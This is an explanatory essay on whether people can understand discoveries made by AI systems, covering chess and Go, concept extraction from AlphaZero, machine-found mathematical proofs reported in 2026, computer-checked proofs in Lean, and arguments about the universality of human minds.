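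Forecasts of how fast algorithms will improve can differ by a century depending on how much more research each doubling in efficiency needs than the last, which nobody has measured well. Suppose each doubling doubles the amount of AI research the same chips can do, and the first takes a year. If each doubling needs one and a half times as much research as the last, the second takes nine months, the third takes less than seven, and the first ten take under four years in total. If each needs three times as much, the second takes eighteen months, the third takes twenty-seven, and the first ten take 113 years in total.

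The calculation also assumes that AI research requires only thinking. Researchers have to train models to test their ideas, and a fixed number of chips can run only so many experiments. If a thousand times as many AI researchers had to share the same chips, most would spend their time waiting for results. They could partly compensate by choosing experiments better or learning more from small ones, but how much this would help is also uncertain.

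METR's finding does not settle the question, because AI companies were also buying more chips throughout that year. The gains would support Patel's view only if they continued without additional chips. A rougher test may come in 2027, when Kokotajlo expects superintelligence and Erdil expects AI that can win any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry about as fast as a person.

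## Whether people can follow what machines discover, 2016–2026

Patel and Erdil disagree about how soon machines will outdo human experts. According to an older objection, language models never can, because they are trained to predict what people wrote, and a perfect prediction would be a perfect imitation. On this argument, a model can't perform better than the people it imitates or have concepts that they lacked.

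### Whether human data set a ceiling

Better performance and new concepts can each occur without the other. Deep Blue used concepts its programmers had taken from human players, such as the value of a bishop or the safety of a king, and beat the world champion because it could examine about 200 million positions a second. A child could invent a new chess concept and still lose every game. The abstraction barrier that Genewein and colleagues describe concerns only concepts.

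A program trained only to imitate people can outperform them if their mistakes differ from one another. Suppose 40% of weak chess players find the right move in some position and the rest split evenly among six wrong ones. A program that predicts these players perfectly gives the right move a probability of 40% and each wrong move 10%. If it always plays the most probable move, it is right every time in this position. Edwin Zhang and colleagues showed this effect in 2024 with a network that had learned only from players rated 1,000 or below. When it chose its most probable moves, it played at about 1,500.

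When most people make the same mistake, the most probable answer is wrong, so a harder test for a model is a question that experts got wrong. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you place n points on a plane. Nine points in a square grid, for example, give 12 such pairs. According to OpenAI, most mathematicians believed that arrangements based on square grids gave essentially the most pairs possible. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. A model that only predicted what mathematicians would say would have given the wrong answer.

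Experts could follow the OpenAI model's disproof. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that they called the method "clever" and "elegant". In Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026), the mathematician Daniel Litt describes the disproof as the first result an AI produced by itself that he finds exciting in its own right.

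The first conclusion is therefore false, at least in mathematics. One reason is that developers no longer train these models only as its premise describes. They also reward correct answers that a program can check. The second conclusion needs a separate test, because a model could solve problems that no mathematician could and still use only concepts it learned from mathematicians.

### Move 37 and four grandmasters

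The best-known example of an unfamiliar idea from a machine is a move in Go. In March 2016, AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's stones on the fourth. Players had learned to avoid this because it seemed to give the opponent too much territory along the side. One of AlphaGo's networks estimated how likely a person was to choose each move, and it put the chance of this one at about one in 10,000. Some commentators thought the move was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and the match by four games to one.

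Professionals worked out what AlphaGo's move 37 accomplished and began to play similar moves, which is some evidence that people can catch up with machines. The move doesn't show what imitation alone can do, because AlphaGo had learned first from human games and then from playing against itself. Minkyu Shin and colleagues later examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the players' decisions had changed little for decades, then improved after programs like AlphaGo appeared. The players also made more moves that nobody had tried before, so they weren't only copying the machine.

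In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to take concepts out of a machine deliberately and teach them to people. They used AlphaZero, which had learned chess without any human games, and treated a concept as a direction in the space of the lists of numbers that encode positions. They looked for positions in which AlphaZero strongly preferred one line of play to another. They then searched for a direction v that satisfied

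v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

for the positions z⁺ along the preferred line and the corresponding positions z⁻ along the rejected one. Many directions can do this, so they chose one that used as few of the numbers as possible.

Most directions found this way are useless, so the team kept a concept only if examples of it could teach an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero to choose better moves in new positions. To find concepts new to people, they also required that patterns from AlphaZero's games explain the concept better than patterns from human games did.

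Four leading grandmasters then each solved a set of puzzles that illustrated some of the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four scored higher on the new puzzles than on the first set, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

This is good evidence that a machine can have useful ideas that strong players lack, and some evidence that those players can learn them. But there were only four players and no control group, and each player solved so few puzzles that the smallest gain could easily be luck. The grandmasters were taught through examples without any explanation in words, so they may have gained a feeling for certain positions without being able to say what they had learned. Chess players often learn from each other this way too.

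### A counterexample in five pages

Mathematics is a better test of whether people can follow a machine, because a proof is supposed to show why its result is true. One of the most famous results of late 2026 concerns operators, which are rules that move every point of a space while respecting addition and scaling. Turning a globe, for example, leaves the points on its axis where they are, so the rotation maps the axis into itself. Mathematicians call a line, plane or larger flat piece with this property an invariant subspace. If coordinates can be complex numbers, every operator on a space with a finite number of dimensions, at least two, has an invariant subspace other than the centre alone and the whole space.

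For decades, nobody knew whether this also holds in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, where each point is an endless list of numbers whose squares have a finite sum. The operator that shifts every list one place to the right, turning (x₁, x₂, x₃, …) into (0, x₁, x₂, …), maps no line into itself. But it maps lists that start with zero to lists that start with zero, so those lists form an invariant subspace.

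On 2 December 2026, Anthropic released a counterexample that an internal Claude model had found, an operator with no invariant subspace of this kind. Antipov's *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (2026) reports that the paper is only five pages long. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports that the auditors rebuilt the accompanying computer proof and ran it through three separate checking programs, all of which accepted it. They also confirmed that the formal statement is about Hilbert spaces, which matters because mathematicians already knew of such operators on Banach spaces, a broader class that need not have a notion of angle.

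Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation before the release, so some people could evidently follow it. *Go Check Yourself* describes the operator as a stack of tiny shifting blocks, and every specialist in the field knows shifts like the one above. The model seems to have found a new way to combine familiar parts.

### Spheres that cannot be smoothed

Two days later, OpenAI released six papers that disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The four-dimensional sphere is the counterpart of an ordinary sphere in which specifying a position takes four coordinates instead of two. Two spaces have the same topology if a map that is continuous in both directions matches their points one to one. They are smoothly equivalent if such a map can also be smooth in both directions, without corners or infinitely steep places.

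GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference between topological and smooth equivalence with y = x³. This curve is smooth, but its inverse, the cube root, is infinitely steep at zero, so the map is not smooth in both directions. The line is still smoothly equivalent to itself, because the map y = x is smooth in both directions. To disprove the conjecture, the model therefore had to find a space with the topology of the four-dimensional sphere and show that no map between the two is smooth in both directions.

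Mathematicians do this with invariants, quantities that must agree if two spaces are equivalent. 新智元's *王炸！OpenAI官宣攻克四维庞加莱猜想，难度比肩黎曼猜想* (2026) describes the two that the papers use. The first produces an algebraic structure with one independent direction for the standard sphere and arbitrarily many for the new spaces. The second comes from equations in mathematical physics for objects called monopoles. It leads to the Yamabe invariant, a number related to curvature that is positive for the standard sphere and −8√2π (about −35.5) for one of the new spaces.

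Both approaches rely on human inventions. The first uses "lasagna modules", which the mathematician Kim Morrison had defined with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, is very excited that the proof follows a research programme Morrison helped develop. The model evidently took this programme much further than its inventors had.

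The computer-checked proof, however, uses the monopoles. It establishes that at least one exotic sphere exists, while the papers argue that there are infinitely many. Morrison, one of the people best placed to understand the lasagna argument, jokes that since nobody has a computer-checked version of it, "maybe it is nonsense!" Morrison has started a project to write one and has invited mathematicians and their AI systems to help.

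The papers also take far longer to read than Claude's. Together they run to about 465 pages, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想*.

### An example too large to write down

The third result concerns polytopes, shapes with flat faces in any number of dimensions. A cube has three dimensions and six faces, and you can get from any corner to any other along at most three edges. In 1957, Warren Hirsch proposed that the number of edges needed never exceeds the number of faces minus the number of dimensions, which for the cube is 6 − 3 = 3. In 2010, Francisco Santos found a polytope that needs about 5% more edges than this limit allows. Mathematicians then asked whether some polynomial in the numbers of faces and dimensions, such as their product or that product cubed, always gives a high enough limit.

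They cared about the answer because of the simplex method, a standard way to find the best plan, such as an airline's schedule, under many constraints. The possible plans form a polytope, and the textbook version of the method moves along its edges from corner to corner. If even the shortest route is sometimes very long, the method must sometimes be slow.

In November 2026, an OpenAI model proved that no polynomial gives a high enough limit on the length of the routes. Huiberts adds in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the result is stronger than the question required, because the routes remain too long even if each step can cross a whole low-dimensional face. The practical effect is small because real programs don't follow the textbook version. The smallest polytope in the proof has about 10^(10^19) dimensions, a number with ten billion billion digits.

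Nobody could list the corners of such a shape, but that doesn't stop people from understanding the result. *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the disproof takes 57 pages and that OpenAI has not disclosed how much its researchers steered the work.

Huiberts, who works on the simplex method, had not looked at the disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture but believed it because it came with a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Kalai, who had led an online collaboration in 2010 that tried to settle the conjecture, welcomed the disproof in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (2026) and reported that Jesús De Loera was planning a seminar on it and related results. Experts accepted the result within days, before many of them had learned why it is true.

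### How a proof can be certain without being understood

A proof in Lean breaks an argument into steps so small that a program can check each one against fixed rules. The core of the program is short enough for people to inspect, and they can guard against errors in it by running the same proof through an independently written checker. If every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps, the conclusion follows from the axioms. A user can therefore check a proof without knowing what the argument is about.

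Understanding a proof means knowing which steps matter, why the author took them and what would go wrong without them. Someone who understands a proof can often explain it in a few sentences or adapt it to another problem. The computer proof about invariant subspaces depends on 55,855 definitions, theorems and other items. Reading one a minute for eight hours a day would take almost four months, and you might finish sure that the theorem is true but not know why. The five-page paper gives the same result in a form that a specialist can understand.

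Nobody has a short explanation for some of the best play that computers have found in chess. Computers have worked out perfect play for every position with seven pieces or fewer, and in some of these positions forcing checkmate takes more than 500 moves. The database proves that each move is best, but grandmasters can't explain many of them. There may be no explanation much shorter than the list of moves, in which case even a superintelligence couldn't give a short one.

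People also still have to read the statement that a computer check has verified. If somebody's formal definition of an exotic sphere accidentally included the ordinary one, a proof that exotic spheres exist would be correct under that definition but wouldn't show that real exotic spheres exist. Reading the statement takes much less work than reading the proof, but it requires somebody who understands the subject.

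People have also written mathematics that other experts couldn't follow. In 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki released a proof of the abc conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. The proof took hundreds of pages and depended on new concepts he had invented. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix simplified his theory and concluded that a crucial step fails, but Mochizuki replied that they had removed something essential. Putera started a discussion on LessWrong about whether Lean could settle the matter. Mochizuki wants a formal version, but the two sides might then argue about whether its definitions capture his theory.

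That problem would arise only if the formal proof failed. The abc conjecture can be stated in a few lines of ordinary arithmetic, so if Lean verified a complete proof, mathematicians could accept the result without agreeing about the concepts used to prove it. The dispute also suggests that new concepts can make a proof hard to follow even when a person wrote it. The machine proofs of 2026 may have been easier to accept partly because they used few new concepts.

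### New results from old concepts

In Putera's thread, one commenter argues that mathematicians should call a result original only if it involves novel concepts, because much of their work is finding better definitions. The thread began with a proof by GPT-5.4 Pro that Jared Lichtman, an expert on the problem, said was from "The Book", Erdős's name for an imaginary volume in which God keeps the most elegant proof of every theorem. A proof can be elegant without a new concept, and elegance is a sign that people understand it. Noga Alon of Princeton similarly told Scientific American that GPT-5.6 Sol's proof of another old conjecture, about covering networks with loops, was surprisingly short.

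Searches for elliptic curves are the clearest case of progress without new concepts. An elliptic curve has an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, and number theorists look for points on it whose coordinates are fractions or whole numbers. One is (3, 5), because 25 = 27 − 2. The tangent at that point meets the curve again at (1.29, 0.383), and repeating the process gives infinitely many points. The rank of a curve is the number of independent starting points that each generate infinitely many others in this way. This curve has rank 1.

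Nobody knows whether the ranks of elliptic curves have an upper limit. In 2006, Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28. The record stood until 2024, when Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun found one of rank at least 29, using a conventional computer search that built on the 2006 technique. The computer could test far more curves than a person could, but people worked out where it should look. So a machine can help people reach new results without contributing any new concepts.

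The AI results of late 2026 also seem to rely on familiar concepts. Morrison recognised the concepts in the Poincaré papers, and the invariant subspace paper works with shifts. But this is weak evidence about what machines could do. Developers train these models on human mathematics and want output that people can check, so we should expect to see ideas in familiar terms first. AlphaZero, the system from which researchers extracted the unfamiliar chess concepts, had neither influence.

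Any new concept a machine introduced in a computer-checked proof would be translatable into existing mathematics. The proof checker Lean, for example, accepts a new term only if it is defined using terms already in the system. But the definition might be a thousand pages long, which would make it too long for people to use.

### The argument from universality

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people could eventually understand anything that any mind can explain. He holds that human minds, like universal computers, could run any program given enough time and memory, so other minds might be faster than ours or remember more, but could not understand anything that would always be beyond us.

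In *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, Rule and Piantadosi (2025) develop a version of this argument in reply to Fodor. Fodor claimed that nobody can learn a fundamentally new concept, because learning consists of testing hypotheses, and you can't test a hypothesis you can't already express. He concluded that a mind's power to express concepts is fixed from birth. Rule and Piantadosi answer that if a mind can express every possible computation, and concepts are computations, it has no expressive power left to gain. Similarly, writing a program in Python doesn't enable Python to compute anything it couldn't compute before.

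Rule and Piantadosi give two reasons to think human minds are universal. The first is that Alan Turing based his theoretical machine on a person calculating with pencil and paper. The second is that people learn to use systems that mathematicians have proved universal. They say we could not use such systems, or reason about their behaviour, if our own minds were not universal. One of these systems, Rule 110, is a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours.

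A person needs only a table with eight entries and a lot of patience to follow Rule 110. They could run a bridge-design program by colouring in cells and never learn that it had anything to do with bridges. Rule and Piantadosi make the stronger claim that people can also construct and analyse effectively any computation, and the ability to carry out the steps is not enough evidence for that. Undecidable problems also limit how far people or machines can analyse programs.

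They also accept that time and memory limit real people, but describe a way around part of this limit. Suppose a mind can combine at most five symbols at once, so it can't form a concept that needs six. If it groups three symbols under one new name and the other three under another, it can combine the two names to express the concept. Psychologists call this chunking. By making chunks out of chunks, the same mind could deal with 25 symbols in two stages and 125 in three. Mathematicians do this when they define a derivative and then use the word in a longer definition. Chunking explains how people with small working memories can understand large subjects, but it needs material that divides into meaningful parts, and the 500-move checkmate may not divide that way.

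Critics of the universality argument ask which people have universal minds. Someone with an IQ of 80 might never understand quantum mechanics, even with endless time and a good library. If that person's mind isn't universal, there must be an IQ at which minds become universal, and nobody has given a reason to put it at 90 rather than 110. If universality is a matter of degree, there is no obvious reason to think the cleverest humans already have all of it. And if everyone's mind is universal, universality doesn't guarantee that a person can understand quantum mechanics.

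A defender can say that the person lacks only the right training, motivation or tools. This may be true more often than we think, since most people in 1500 couldn't read. But we learn little about actual people if "enough time and memory" can mean a million years and a memory nobody has. A person would need almost two years to work through one second of a chess program's calculations by hand.

The argument also covers only knowledge that a computer could represent. It doesn't imply that anyone could learn what sonar feels like to a bat.

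### Wolfram on bigger brains

In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), Wolfram accepts that computation has no higher level for a larger brain to reach, but wonders whether a brain with 100 trillion neurons could do something as new as human language. By his rough count, a cat has 100 million neurons and can't use language as we do, while people have 100 billion and can combine words into endless new sentences.

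A bigger brain might have a larger stock of concepts. A human language has perhaps 30,000 common words, while an artificial network can contain millions of clusters of activity that act somewhat like concepts and mostly have no names. We could invent words for every pattern of clouds, but we have had no reason to. A bigger brain might keep track of millions of such patterns and use them to predict things that we have to simulate step by step. Many of the clusters in a network may be useful only inside that network, as Wolfram acknowledges, so we can't infer from their number how many concepts we are missing.

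A bigger brain might also have more working memory, which would allow a more complicated language. Most people have trouble with "The mouse the cat the dog chased caught escaped", although it obeys the rules of English. It means that the dog chased the cat, the cat caught the mouse and the mouse escaped. A mind with more working memory might speak in sentences nested twenty deep and find them easy. We could rewrite each one as a series of short sentences, though the result would be longer.

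Wolfram is cautiously hopeful that we could understand something about minds much larger than ours. We have a general theory of computation that lets us describe any mind that computes, so explaining these minds to us would be different from explaining algebra to a cat, which has no such theory.

The reply is that a person can follow each step without grasping the whole. Reading the short sentences one at a time works if you need only a few of them to understand the next, but it fails if the meaning depends on how thousands fit together and no smaller group means anything by itself. Pen and paper can store all the sentences, but they don't let you think about them together, as Towell said of a notebook with 500 quantities. A bigger brain could then directly see a pattern that we could only verify, just as Huiberts accepted the Hirsch result before reading the proof.

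No result from 2026 is known to be beyond human understanding. Grandmasters learned something from AlphaZero's examples, and mathematicians have restated machine proofs in their own terms, though it takes work. Scientific American describes two mathematicians who went through a result on the equations of fluid flow step by step, trying to understand it and rewrite it so that colleagues could follow it.

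People may run out of time to study machine discoveries before the discoveries become too hard for them to understand. 新智元 reports that OpenAI's public collection already contains 736 mathematical manuscripts and that its models used about three hours of computing per result on average. A mathematician who spent one week on each manuscript would need about fourteen years to read them all. Machines could help by writing better explanations, but they could also use the same hours to produce more theorems.
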